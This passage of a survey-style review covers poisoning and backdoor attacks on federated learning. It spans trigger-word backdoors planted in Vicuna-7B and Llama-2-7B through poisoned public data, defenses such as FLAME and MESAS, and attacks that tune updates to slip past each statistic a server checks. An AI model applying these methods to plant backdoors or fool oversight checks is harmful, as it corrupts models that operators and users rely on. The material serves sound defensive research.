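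One of their results does not fit the account that backdoors on rare inputs last longer. On Sentiment140, a dataset of tweets, they used the edge-case tweets about Yorgos Lanthimos. After the last attack, backdoor accuracy averaged only 26.9% for the simpler attacker and 29.9% with Anticipate. The director's name is rare, but the words of praise around it are not, and honest clients keep training the model to treat praise as positive. If that is the explanation, a backdoor can be erased even when its inputs are rare as a whole, because they share most of their features with common data.

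Wen and colleagues designed the attack for servers that use only a norm bound, and they confirm that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median can stop it. They recommend adding such defenses while keeping the norm bound, which is still needed to stop an attacker from replacing the model.

### Larger models

The networks in these comparisons are small. Zhang, Panda and colleagues included GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters, but the direct comparison of backdoors and sabotage uses small image classifiers. A natural next step is to repeat that comparison in federated fine-tuning of large language models. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defense for this setting, describes backdoors there as still underexplored.

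Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, to answer factual questions. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains only small added matrices, whose size depends on a number called the rank. None of the ten clients was malicious. The poisoned examples reached them through public or crowd-sourced data, which an attacker could poison by posting examples online. Each poisoned example contained a trigger, either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a meaningless string such as "cf", and taught the model to give the attacker's answer.

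With 10% of the training data poisoned and spread over all clients, the model gave the attacker's answer to between 93% and nearly 100% of triggered questions, and it still answered ordinary questions about as well as before. Poisoning 2% of the data was enough for a success rate above 70%. The backdoor was weaker when fewer clients held the poison. When one of the ten clients had 10% of its examples poisoned, the backdoor succeeded less than 1% of the time. With four such clients it succeeded more than 60% of the time, although 4% of all the data was then poisoned, twice the amount that gave over 70% when every client had some.

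This works like the slow accumulation of the tail backdoor, except that many clients push a little in the same direction instead of one client pushing for many rounds. Zhao and colleagues did not test a norm bound, but a bound relative to the median would probably remove nothing. Every client follows the protocol, and if everyone's data contains a little poison, there is no reason for any update to be unusually long. Krum and FreqFed, a filter that examines the frequency components of updates, kept the backdoor near zero while fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, and failed above that.

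*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that backdoors in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are harder to plant with a LoRA rank of 512 than with 1,024 or with full fine-tuning. That agrees with what Wang and colleagues found in smaller networks. Zhao and colleagues, however, used a rank of only 4 and still got close to 100% success. Apparently, linking a fixed word to a fixed answer takes very little capacity, while planting false content in medical or other answers takes much more. The attacker in *When the Aggregator Cheats* is also the server itself, so no norm bound limits its updates. Neither of these experiments can show whether a backdoor keeps its advantage over general sabotage when a server limits the updates to a model of this size.

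## Adding more checks: how each extra statistic raises the attacker's cost

A norm bound limits only the size of each update, and an update can stay within that limit while planting a backdoor on rare inputs. If the server checks several statistics, an update that looks normal on one may look unusual on another. Each added check restricts the attacker further, but it also makes the server more likely to reject honest clients with unusual data.

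### FLAME: filtering strong updates and drowning weak ones

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, built a defense around a dilemma for the attacker. A malicious update trained on a lot of mislabeled data points in a different direction from honest ones, and a boosted update is longer. The attacker can avoid both signs by using little mislabeled data or scaling the update down, but then it barely changes the shared model. In each round of FLAME, the server takes three steps:

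1. It measures the angle between every pair of clients' models, looks for one dense group containing more than half of them, and rejects everything outside that group.
2. It shrinks each remaining update to at most the median length of all the updates it received, including the rejected ones.
3. It averages the results and adds random noise to every parameter, with a standard deviation of $\lambda$ times that median length.

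Noise alone can remove a backdoor, but the amount needed also ruins the model. Nguyen and colleagues showed this with a model that detects malware in the network traffic of household devices, where 40 of 100 clients were malicious and wanted the model to overlook an attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 left backdoor accuracy at 100%. Raising it to 0.10 removed the backdoor but cut ordinary accuracy to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, 0.01 was enough to remove the backdoor, and ordinary accuracy stayed at 100%.

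FLAME also includes a theorem that enough noise makes a model "backdoor-free". The theorem relies on differential privacy, which lets a change in the data alter the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The proof covers only linear models, and the setting for images is $\varepsilon = 3705$. A factor of $e^{3705}$ is too large to rule anything out, so the evidence for FLAME comes from its experiments.

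FLAME's experimental results look strong. On CIFAR-10, the penalty attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached a backdoor accuracy of 81.9% with no defense and 0% with FLAME. Ordinary accuracy with FLAME was 91.9%, against 92.2% without any attack. The coordinate-wise median also stopped that backdoor, but ordinary accuracy fell to 50.1%. For the tail backdoor with Southwest planes, FLAME reduced backdoor accuracy from 42.8% to 4.0%, but ordinary accuracy also fell, from 84.3% to 79.3%.

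Nguyen and colleagues argue that general sabotage faces the same dilemma, and they tested this with one attack from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. With no defense, the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.16% to 46.72%. With FLAME, accuracy was 91.31%. But the attack was designed to defeat Krum, so the test doesn't show what an attack designed to defeat FLAME could do. In the comparison by Mouri and colleagues, FLAME did much worse against Min-Max, Min-Sum and XFED, none of which targets it either.

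In the test most relevant to the dilemma, the attacker tried to blend in. Of the 200 clients in the network-traffic task, 80 were malicious, and each of those mislabeled a random share of its data, between 5% and 20%. Their models therefore filled the gap between honest and heavily poisoned ones. Every update the filter rejected was honest, and with filtering alone the backdoor's success rate reached 100%. Adding clipping and noise cut it to 0%, even though most of the updates still in the average were malicious. This supports the claim that well-disguised updates are weak, at least on a task this easy.

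### Why a disguise term for every check doesn't work

*Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) explains why an attacker who adds a penalty for each statistic to the training loss tends to fail. Suppose the loss for the main task and the backdoor is 10, one penalty is 1 and another is 0.0001. Eliminating the smallest penalty lowers the total by only 0.0001, and the optimizer can gain as much by reducing the other penalty by 0.01%. Training therefore mostly reduces the larger terms and leaves the statistic with the smallest penalty almost as suspicious as before.

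Their remedy is to multiply each disguise term so that all terms start at the same size as the largest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,(\lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2 + \cdots)$$

In the example, $\lambda_1$ is 10 and $\lambda_2$ is 100,000. The attacker computes these factors once, at the start, because recomputing them during training gave worse results. Krauß and Dmitrienko also tried a method that looks for a solution where no objective can improve without another getting worse, but it ruined the models' accuracy. Their attacker can also copy some parameters, such as the last layer, from a model it has trained honestly, and poison only the rest.

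They tested this attacker against nine existing defenses and their own, MESAS. In the main set-up, 9 of 20 clients were malicious, which is close to the limit for any majority-based defense. All clients held an even share of CIFAR-10, and the attack took place in a single round after 50 honest rounds. The table gives the shared model's backdoor accuracy after that round, in percent.

| Defense | What it examines | Plain poisoning | More poison, honest last layer | Length matched to honest models |
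|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 42.94 | 63.54 | 83.74 |
| FoolsGold | directions in the last layer | 1.85 | 63.54 | 1.85 |
| Multi-Krum | distances between models | 83.05 | 93.83 | 95.80 |
| FLAME | directions, then clipping and noise | 79.17 | 88.80 | 84.53 |
| FLTrust | direction and length against a trusted update | 23.08 | 45.54 | 74.71 |
| MESAS | six statistics, layer by layer | 1.85 | 1.95 | 1.85 |

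FoolsGold checks only the last layer, so copying that layer from an honest model defeats it completely. Matching the length of honest models does nothing against FoolsGold but triples the backdoor accuracy under FLTrust. Matching the length also lowered the shared model's ordinary accuracy. With no defense, it was 49.2%, about 14 points below what the honest clients alone would have achieved. A server with its own test data would detect such a drop, but Krauß and Dmitrienko assume that servers rarely have any.

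Multi-Krum and FLAME did worse than no defense, and FLAME's 79% is far from the 0% that Nguyen and colleagues reported on the same dataset. The share of malicious clients probably explains much of the gap. When Krauß and Dmitrienko applied FLAME's clustering algorithm by itself, it accepted all nine malicious models and only two honest ones, exactly the 11 needed for a majority of 20 clients. Nine similar malicious models can apparently form the core of the densest group and need only two honest neighbors to pass as the majority.

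### Six statistics at once

MESAS computes six statistics for each client, both for the whole model and for every layer:

- the angle between the client's model and the shared model;
- the length of the update;
- the number of parameters that the update increases;
- the variance of the client's parameters;
- the smallest change to any parameter, ignoring those that didn't change;
- the largest change to any parameter.

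Checking each layer separately matters because a backdoor confined to one layer may hardly change a statistic computed over the whole model. This is also why some recent attacks align backdoor updates with honest ones layer by layer.

For each statistic, the server takes the median across clients instead of setting a fixed limit. It assumes the median comes from an honest client and uses standard statistical tests to check whether values above the median are distributed like those below it. It also flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. If a test finds a significant difference, the server splits the clients into two groups by that statistic and removes the smaller one. It repeats the procedure on the remaining clients until no test finds anything.

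Some statistics are hard to imitate by training. The number of parameters that increased changes only when a parameter's change crosses zero, so its gradient is zero everywhere else and gives the optimizer no direction. The largest change depends on one parameter at a time, so if training reduces it, another parameter's change becomes the largest. The attacker may have to clip the remaining extremes after training.

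Krauß and Dmitrienko made the attacker imitate more and more statistics. With the rescaled loss, it could match the angle, the length, and the smallest and largest changes together, but the variance and the count still revealed it. In a few experiments it also matched the variance, though ordinary accuracy "suffered immensely", and matching the count too proved impossible.

This is the clearest evidence that extra checks make the attack harder, but the main text gives no backdoor accuracy for these combined attempts. "Impossible" also applies only to the methods they tried. An attacker could replace the count with a smooth approximation that has a usable gradient, which is not among the alternatives they list. Editing the update after training might be even simpler. A parameter that decreased by one millionth could increase by one millionth instead, which would change the count by one and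 barely affect the model's behavior.

The untargeted attacks in the comparison were also crude: random labels, reversed signs and added noise. MESAS classified at least 95% of clients correctly against each, but an attack whose updates stay within the natural spread of honest updates would be a harder test.

### Replacing the weights with constraints

Rescaling puts the disguise terms on the same scale, but each term still pulls the update toward a typical honest value, even though the server accepts a range. If honest updates have lengths between 4 and 6, a penalty that pulls toward 5 discourages the attacker from using other lengths the server would accept.

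*Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) treats each metric's honest range as a separate constraint. Write $m_i(\delta)$ for the value of metric $i$ for update $\delta$, and $l_i$ and $u_i$ for the ends of its honest range, which the attacker can estimate by training honest models on clean data. The problem becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(w_t+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad l_i \le m_i(\delta) \le u_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

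This is the attacker's original problem of maximizing harm within an acceptance region, with the region spelled out one statistic at a time. A standard way to solve such problems gives each limit a multiplier $\mu_i$, which starts small and changes during training. For an upper limit, the attacker adds $\mu_i\,(m_i(\delta)-u_i)$ to the loss, trains for a while, and then updates the multiplier:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \mu_i + \rho\,(m_i(\delta) - u_i)\}$$

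Here $\rho$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. Lower limits work the same way with the signs reversed.

Updating the multiplier during optimization removes the problem of scale. Suppose a metric has an upper limit of 0.0002 and the update's value is 0.0003. As a fixed penalty, the excess of 0.0001 is negligible. With $\rho = 1000$, the multiplier grows by 0.1 each time the attacker updates it, and it keeps growing until the penalty is large enough that the optimizer reduces the excess. Once the value is well inside its range, the multiplier falls back toward zero, and the attacker can use the remaining freedom for the backdoor. Alternating minimization also avoids fixed weights, but balancing its steps becomes harder with every added check.

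Even with constraints, the method needs a gradient for each metric, so the count of increased parameters remains a problem unless the attacker approximates it. The ranges may also conflict, so that no update with a working backdoor satisfies all of them. The multipliers then keep rising until the constraint terms outweigh the backdoor objective, which is what a defender hopes to achieve by using many checks.

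### Testing whether the last update got through

An attacker who doesn't know which statistics the server uses can't write down these constraints. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) proposes an attack called CHAMP that learns from the shared model instead. Each round, the server publishes a new model, and the attacker tests it for traces of its own previous update.

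For this, the attacker trains six small reference models on its own data, three with poisoned examples and three without. It shows all six pictures that contain the trigger and trains a simple classifier to tell the outputs of poisoned models from those of clean ones. Applied to the shared model, the classifier gives a value $v_t$ between 0 and 1, the estimated degree to which the backdoor has got in. The attacker averages this value over the last few rounds and trains its next update on

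$$\mathcal{L}^t = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pois}} + \alpha_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prox}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - \bar{v}_t$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prox}}$ measures the distance from the previous shared model. When the backdoor seems missing, $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the attacker focuses on disguising the update. When the backdoor seems present, the disguise term shrinks and the attacker poisons more strongly.

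McGaughey and colleagues tested CHAMP with ten clients, one of them malicious. Every client took part in every round, and the data was divided evenly among them. The backdoor trigger is a white 3-by-3-pixel square. The table gives backdoor accuracy in percent, first for ordinary, undisguised data poisoning, then for CHAMP. RLR reverses the learning rate for parameters on which too few clients agree, DAI filters updates by direction, and RFA uses the geometric median of the updates, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

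| Rule | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 3.1 / 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4 / 99.2 | 1.4 / 83.0 |
| Bulyan | 0.0 / 96.1 | 0.8 / 82.1 |
| DAI | 0.2 / 98.4 | 2.5 / 33.6 |
| RLR | 29.9 / 99.8 | 26.2 / 97.4 |
| Median | 24.3 / 20.4 | 18.4 / 29.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4 / 26.2 | 23.1 / 37.4 |
| RFA | 99.8 / 98.0 | 43.4 / 45.7 |
| FoolsGold | 98.8 / 98.6 | 47.0 / 47.5 |

McGaughey and colleagues report an average increase of 47.07% in attack success. This must mean percentage points, because the differences in the table average about 46.9 points, while the relative increase against Krum alone is more than thirtyfold. The gain averages about 82 points for the first five rules in the table and about 2.5 for the other four.

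Four of those first five rules choose which clients to include, so an accepted update has a large effect, most of all under Krum. Krum also favors short updates, so staying close to the previous shared model directly helps an update get selected. That probably explains why CHAMP failed against Krum when it measured closeness by angle, reaching 2.5% on CIFAR-10 instead of 100%.

The headline figure also depends on the distance measure. The results in the table use different measures for different rules, which an attacker who doesn't know the rule couldn't do. With the Huber loss, which McGaughey and colleagues recommend for that situation, the average gain on CIFAR-10 is about 38 points instead of 43. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of feedback, because the baseline has no disguise at all. In a separate experiment that comes closer to isolating it, an attacker that used the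 backdoor's visible success rate as feedback got past the filters but then kept poisoning too cautiously, whereas the classifier detected traces of the backdoor earlier.

CHAMP was tested against only one defense at a time, and neither FLAME nor MESAS was among them. Its disguise term controls a single distance, so the attack might well fail against a server that checks the count or the variance. But the attacker would learn from the feedback that its updates were being rejected, and it could combine that feedback with separate constraints on other statistics.

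### Coordinated attackers against a check on history

A server can also check each client's updates against that client's history, as the defense MUD-HoG does to identify attackers. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a framework called Fed-ADR, which includes an attack that gets past MUD-HoG. Malicious clients first send their updates to the orchestrator, a machine the attacker controls. The attacker knows the server's defense, and the orchestrator can simulate it. The orchestrator can't see the honest updates, so it estimates their distribution from the malicious clients' unaltered updates. It then adjusts each poisoned update with random perturbations so that the update passes the defense.

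On handwritten digits, accuracy under MUD-HoG dropped from 92.62% to 9.22%, about the level of random guessing. The attack is stealthy only in that the server classifies malicious clients as honest, since any operator would notice that the model had stopped working.

Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum with colluders in mind, and the attack of Baruch and colleagues already relied on cooperation. Shaaban and colleagues therefore overstate the novelty of Fed-ADR when they say that existing defenses assume attackers who don't collude. Fed-ADR adds a mixture of targeted and untargeted attackers under one coordinator, which adapts their updates in every round. The malicious clients don't communicate with each other, but they all contact the same machine, and Mouri and colleagues expect a firewall to notice that kind of traffic.

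Shaaban and colleagues also propose a countermeasure in which the server predicts each client's update from its earlier ones, flags clients that deviate, and reconstructs clean updates for the affected rounds. This restored accuracy from about 9% to 90% with at most a twentieth of the computation needed for retraining. The method depends on a reliable history, so a client that poisons its updates from the beginning would presumably be harder to catch.

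### Honest clients that the checks reject

Studies of filters mostly report whether the backdoor survived, but some of their figures also show how many honest clients were rejected. FLAME's filter keeps one dense group of updates and discards the rest, whether or not anyone is attacking. In the next-word task on Reddit posts, only 22.2% of the updates it rejected were poisoned. This fits a round of 100 clients in which the filter rejected all 10 attackers and 35 of the 90 honest clients. In the network-traffic task, 59.5% of the rejected updates were poisoned, which fits a round in which the filter rejected all 25 attackers and 17 of the 75 honest clients.

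The attackers who mislabeled random shares of their data did more damage by this measure. Judging from the figures for that test, FLAME rejected about 82 of the 120 honest clients and accepted about 75 of the 80 malicious ones. The backdoor failed, but most honest clients had no influence on the model in that round.

MESAS rejected few honest clients in most tests. Against a backdoor that leaves the labels of its training pictures correct, however, it removed 9 of the 11 honest clients, leaving two to form the new shared model. Krauß and Dmitrienko attribute this to an unusual honest client in a round with the maximum number of attackers. Against an attack that used a faint pattern spread across the whole picture, MESAS removed 5 of 11 honest clients. When the attacking clients had random labels, it rejected one honest client, while Multi-Krum rejected five. FLTrust gave zero weight to 7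 of 11 honest updates when the attacker had adapted to it.

MESAS uses the significance level of its tests as its threshold, which Krauß and Dmitrienko set at 0.0001 for evenly divided data and 0.03 when clients hold different mixes of classes. On the uneven data, MESAS with the 0.03 threshold reduced backdoor accuracy to 2.4%, while every other defense left it above 50%. But a server rarely knows how much its clients' data differ, and the choice of threshold matters because MESAS runs so many tests. One pass involves 342 tests, since MESAS applies three tests to each of six statistics for 18 layers and the whole model. If the tests were independent and no one were attacking, about ten would be significant by chance at the 0.03 threshold, while an average of about 0.03 would at 0.0001. The tests aren't independent, so the true number may be quite different. Krauß and Dmitrienko report that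 a 100-round run with MESAS reached about the same accuracy as a run without an attack.

Extra checks also take computing time. MESAS took 24 seconds a round for 20 clients, compared with 0.12 seconds for a plain average. FLAME requires access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Nguyen and colleagues therefore built a version in which two servers compute the result together without either having access to a client's update. A round with their largest model and 100 clients took about six hours.

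Rejecting honest clients need not slow training much. With no attackers, FLAME needed on average 1.67 extra rounds, and at most four, to reach 99% of its normal accuracy on the traffic data. That is reassuring if the server rejects different clients from round to round. If it rejects the same clients every time, the model may never learn from them, as happened under Krum to the honest client with photographs of WOW planes. Average accuracy would hardly reveal this, because the model would fail on rare inputs that only those clients hold.

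## Damage at realistic scale and over many rounds

Many of the experiments so far gave the attacker a fifth of the clients or more. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such shares far larger than an attacker could control in practice. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients, a share allowed in earlier work on attacks, would control 250 million phones. The researchers' experiments compromise as few as 0.01% of clients, in systems with thousands of clients where the server picks a few dozen per round.

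### What an attacker could plausibly control

Federated learning comes in two forms. In the cross-device form, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or other personal devices, and the server picks a small fraction of them each round. In the cross-silo form, the clients are 2 to 100 organizations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

For phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit on compromised clients at about 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. These limits are expert judgments based on surveys and discussions among practitioners, not measurements. Two of the four researchers work at Google, so they know such systems well but also have some interest in the answer.

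Their argument is mainly about cost. Model poisoning requires breaking the operating system's protections on each compromised device. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each, rent an existing botnet, or take over a popular app. Controlling 0.01% of a billion installations would take 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million at that price. The attacker would also have to evade anti-malware and anti-abuse services and pay engineers to keep up with frequent changes in the training tasks. Anyone with that kind of access could make money more directly through stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider who could reach 10% or more of the devices through the app itself would probably control the server too.

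The cost argument applies best to criminals who want money. Shejwalkar and colleagues also suggest that a company might want to make a competitor's model slightly worse, and such a company might be able to afford $2.5 million.

They think model poisoning is implausible when the participants are organizations, because the attacker would have to stay inside a bank's or hospital's professionally maintained systems throughout training. For this setting, they tested only data poisoning by the organizations' own customers or patients. It had a negligible effect even when the server used the plain average, whether the bad data was concentrated in a few organizations or spread over all of them.

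### Projected gradient ascent

Shejwalkar and colleagues also wanted a stronger attack than the existing ones, so that a good result for the server would not just reflect a weak attacker. In each round, projected gradient ascent works as follows:

1. The attacker trains honestly on the compromised devices and computes the average length $\tau$ of the resulting updates. If the server uses a norm bound, $\tau$ is the bound itself.
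2. Starting from the shared model, the attacker trains with the sign of every step reversed, so that the error on clean data rises.
3. The attacker subtracts the shared model from the result and rescales the difference to length $\tau$. This gives the poisoned update $\delta$.
4. The attacker multiplies $\delta$ by a series of factors $\gamma$, starting at 1. For each factor, it simulates the server's rule $F$ on the honest updates it has, plus one copy of $\gamma\delta$ for each of the $m$ compromised clients in the round.
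5. All compromised clients send the version that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest average:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\max_{\gamma}\; \Big\lVert F\big(\underbrace{\gamma\delta,\dots,\gamma\delta}_{m},\, \Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_{n'}\big) - \bar\Delta \Big\rVert$$

Here $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_{n'}$ are the honest updates that the attacker can compute, and $\bar\Delta$ is their average.

The last two steps depend on the aggregation rule. Under a norm bound, the attacker doesn't need to search and scales the update to length $\tau$, the longest that the server leaves unchanged. Under Multi-Krum, the attacker searches for the largest factor at which the rule still selects all the copies. Plain averaging has no check, so the attacker multiplies by a factor such as $10^{20}$.

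Min-Max chooses its direction from a short list of candidates. Gradient ascent instead finds a direction that is harmful for the particular model and data, so it should do more damage with an update of the same length.

In the simpler data-poisoning attack, compromised clients train on mislabeled examples, and the attacker chooses how many. Using more examples makes the update longer and more harmful, but also easier to filter. On FEMNIST, honest clients held about 24 examples each, and Multi-Krum discarded most of the poisoned updates when compromised clients trained on only slightly more than that.

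### What the attacks cost at small fractions

Shejwalkar and colleagues divided FEMNIST among 34,000 clients, 50 of which took part in each round. They divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients and Purchase among 5,000, with 25 taking part in each round for both datasets. The table gives the attack impact in percentage points.

| Compromised fraction and attack | Plain average | Norm bound, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean |
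|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, data poisoning | FEMNIST 2 or 5, CIFAR-10 1.5, Purchase 0.1 | at most 1 |
| 0.01%, model poisoning | FEMNIST 10 or 2, CIFAR-10 3.7, Purchase 9.0 | at most 1 |
| 1%, either | high for model poisoning | below 1 in most settings |
| 0.1%, model poisoning for 5,000 rounds | not tested | under 5 for the norm bound, none for the other two |

FEMNIST has two figures under the plain average because the paper's introduction and results section report different values. In the 0.01% row, the CIFAR-10 experiment presumably simulates that rate by including a compromised client in a matching share of rounds, since 0.01% of its 1,000 clients would be a tenth of a client.

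The losses are small mainly because most rounds include only honest clients. With 50 clients a round, a compromised client takes part in about one round in 200 if 0.01% of clients are compromised, and about one in 20 if 0.1% are.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that a norm bound is enough to protect real cross-device systems against untargeted poisoning, and they question the need for more elaborate rules. A norm bound requires no more server computation than a plain average. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, so a round of 5,000 clients requires about 12.5 million comparisons between vectors that may have millions of entries each. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that the elaborate rules weren't clearly better when the attacker had more clients. With 10% of clients compromised, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than the norm bound on FEMNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10.

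They go further and claim that even the plain average converges to high accuracy under attack. That claim depends heavily on how they measure damage. Under the plain average, a single update multiplied by $10^{20}$ destroys the shared model, and in 500 rounds on FEMNIST with 0.01% of clients compromised, the server would pick a compromised client at least once in roughly nine runs out of ten. The reported loss is still small because attack impact compares the best accuracy reached in any round with and without the attack, and a model can come close to its best before the server first picks a compromised client. An operator would notice the collapse and could go back to a saved copy, so the figure reflects the accuracy a careful operator could recover.

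The measure matters less for the three robust rules, where no single update can ruin the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran the 5,000-round test to see whether slow, continuous poisoning would eventually break a robust rule, but accuracy under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean rose. This result is reassuring for the attack they used, but that attack recomputes its direction each round from the current shared model.

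### Why damage in one round is a poor guide

Suppose the attacker moves the shared model by a distance $b$ in every round. After $T$ rounds, the total displacement satisfies

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2 + 2\sum_{s<t}\delta_s\cdot\delta_t$$

If poisoned updates shift the model by a distance $b$ in each of $T$ rounds, the square of the total shift is the sum of the squared steps, $b^2T$, plus the sum of the inner products between different steps. If the steps point in unrelated directions, those products are about zero, and the model ends up about $b\sqrt{T}$ from where it would have been. If all steps point the same way, every product is $b^2$ and the distance is $bT$. After 100 rounds, the distance is $10b$ for unrelated steps and $100b$ for aligned ones. After 5,000 rounds, it is about $71b$ and $5{,}000b$. A server that measures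 bias one round at a time gets the same value, $b$, in both cases.

Honest clients' updates undo part of the displacement an attacker causes, as they do with backdoors. If they undo 1% of the accumulated displacement per round, it levels off at $100b$ when the attacker's steps all point in one direction and at about $7b$ when the directions are unrelated. If they undo 20% per round, it levels off at $5b$ and about $1.7b$, respectively. A consistent direction therefore helps the attacker most when honest training corrects the displacement slowly.

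### PoisonedFL

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured how consistent earlier attacks are from one round to the next. They counted how often a malicious update changed sign for a given parameter, switching between pushing it up and pushing it down. A rate of 50% would mean that successive rounds are unrelated. They ran the test on handwritten digits with trimmed-mean aggregation.

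For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, the attack from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* changed about 10% of its signs per round, and the shared model's error stayed high. Then the rate rose above 40%, and the model recovered. For MPAF, an attack that pulls the shared model toward a randomly chosen one, the rate was always above 35%.

The formula above gives a rough estimate of how much this limits the attacker. If all steps have equal size and the flips are independent, the model moves about $29b$ in 100 rounds at a flipping rate of 10%, and about $12b$ at a rate of 40%, which is hardly farther than random steps would move it.

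PoisonedFL, their own attack, fixes the direction once. Before training starts, the attacker draws a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, for every parameter, and keeps this list $s$ to the end. In round $t$, all malicious clients send

$$\delta^t = \lambda^t\, v^t \odot s$$

where $\odot$ means that the attacker multiplies the two lists entry by entry, $v^t$ is a list of positive sizes with total length 1, and $\lambda^t$ sets the overall length.

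Xie and colleagues show that moving a trained network far enough in a random direction reduces it almost to guessing, since few parameter settings work as well as those found by training. A random direction may also help the attacker because, in a model with a million parameters, it is almost perpendicular to any honest update, so honest training hardly opposes it at first.

The sizes $v^t$ are chosen to make the update look normal. Honest updates change some parameters much more than others, so an update that changes all of them equally stands out. The attacker cannot see any honest update, but knows how the shared model changed in the last round and what the malicious clients sent. The attacker rescales that malicious update to the length of the model's change, subtracts it from the change, and takes absolute values to estimate the typical honest sizes.

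The poisoned update's length is a multiple of the length of the last change in the shared model, $\lambda^t = c^t\,\lVert w_t - w_{t-1}\rVert$. The multiple $c$ starts at 8. An update that long need not stand out, because honest updates partly cancel in the average, so each can be several times as long as the change they produce together.

The attacker then runs a statistical test on the last 50 rounds and lowers $c$ if the malicious updates don't seem to be getting through. If the server has filtered them out, the shared model's movement should match $s$ in about half of the parameters by chance. In a model with a million parameters, about 501,200 matches are enough to rule out chance at the 1% level. With fewer matches, the attacker multiplies $c$ by 0.7, but never lowers it below 0.5. The test is very sensitive, so the attacker can keep $c$ unchanged even if the updates have only a small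 influence on the model.

### Error rates against nine rules

In this experiment the attacker creates fake clients by registering simulated devices, for example with Android emulators on a laptop, rather than breaking into real users' phones. There are 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. The server picks 10% of them in each round, so about 24 of the 144 chosen clients are fake. The attacker knows only the shared models, which the server sends to every client it picks.

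The table gives the percentage of test images that the final model misclassifies without an attack, under Min-Max and under PoisonedFL. With ten classes, random guessing would misclassify 90%. For Min-Max, Xie and colleagues let the attacker see all honest updates. FLCert trains several models on separate groups of clients and takes a majority vote among them. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round.

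| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.1 / 97.9 / 90.0 | 34.2 / 95.0 / 90.0 |
| Norm bound | 2.3 / 6.9 / 90.3 | 35.0 / 62.9 / 90.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1 / 6.2 / 75.3 | 34.8 / 44.8 / 90.0 |
| Median | 4.7 / 8.5 / 86.5 | 34.5 / 54.6 / 90.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1 / 5.7 / 88.7 | 34.7 / 49.0 / 90.0 |
| FLTrust | 3.4 / 12.6 / 88.7 | 34.8 / 34.3 / 88.8 |
| FLAME | 2.9 / 2.6 / 88.6 | 37.5 / 37.3 / 80.1 |
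| FLCert | 3.3 / 4.6 / 88.1 | 37.9 / 37.7 / 90.0 |
| FLDetector | 4.7 / 95.2 / 90.0 | 34.5 / 90.0 / 90.0 |

Every rule that mostly withstands Min-Max on MNIST fails against PoisonedFL. The FLTrust result is notable because FLTrust largely withstood the attacks in the comparison by Mouri and colleagues. PoisonedFL pushes the model in a random direction, which neither agrees nor disagrees much with the server's trusted update. FLTrust may give such updates only a little weight, but that could be enough to damage the model when they push in the same direction for thousands of rounds.

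The attack did not fully succeed against FLAME on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, where the error was 28.1%, compared with 12.3% without an attack. Under the trimmed mean on the same data, the attack from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* caused an error of 70.0%, compared with 53.9% for this attack, but that attacker knew the aggregation rule and the honest updates.

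Xie and colleagues also tested the effect of the direction separately from that of the length by replacing the carefully chosen length with a factor of 100,000. The attack worked about as well as before under the norm bound, the median and the trimmed mean, because these rules reduce an extreme update's influence without reversing its direction. The attack did much worse against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which discard whole updates.

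They also tried defenses designed for this attack. One counts the sign changes between a client's successive updates and removes the clients with the fewest. It reliably found the fake clients until they flipped about 8% of their signs at random in each round and gave the flipped parameters tiny values. It then found none, and the model still failed. Another defense looks for clients whose updates are too similar, but random noise in the fake updates defeated it. Shrinking the model's total movement to a fixed length lowered the error, but the error stayed high because the attacker still controlled the direction.

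### Whether the two results conflict

Xie and colleagues agree with Shejwalkar and colleagues that nobody could afford to compromise a large fraction of genuine phones, but they disagree about fake ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system keeps fake phones out, and say that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix that before using federated learning. Android has a service that checks whether an app is running on a genuine device, but Xie and colleagues think an attacker can still get in with an emulator.

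| | Back to the Drawing Board | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|
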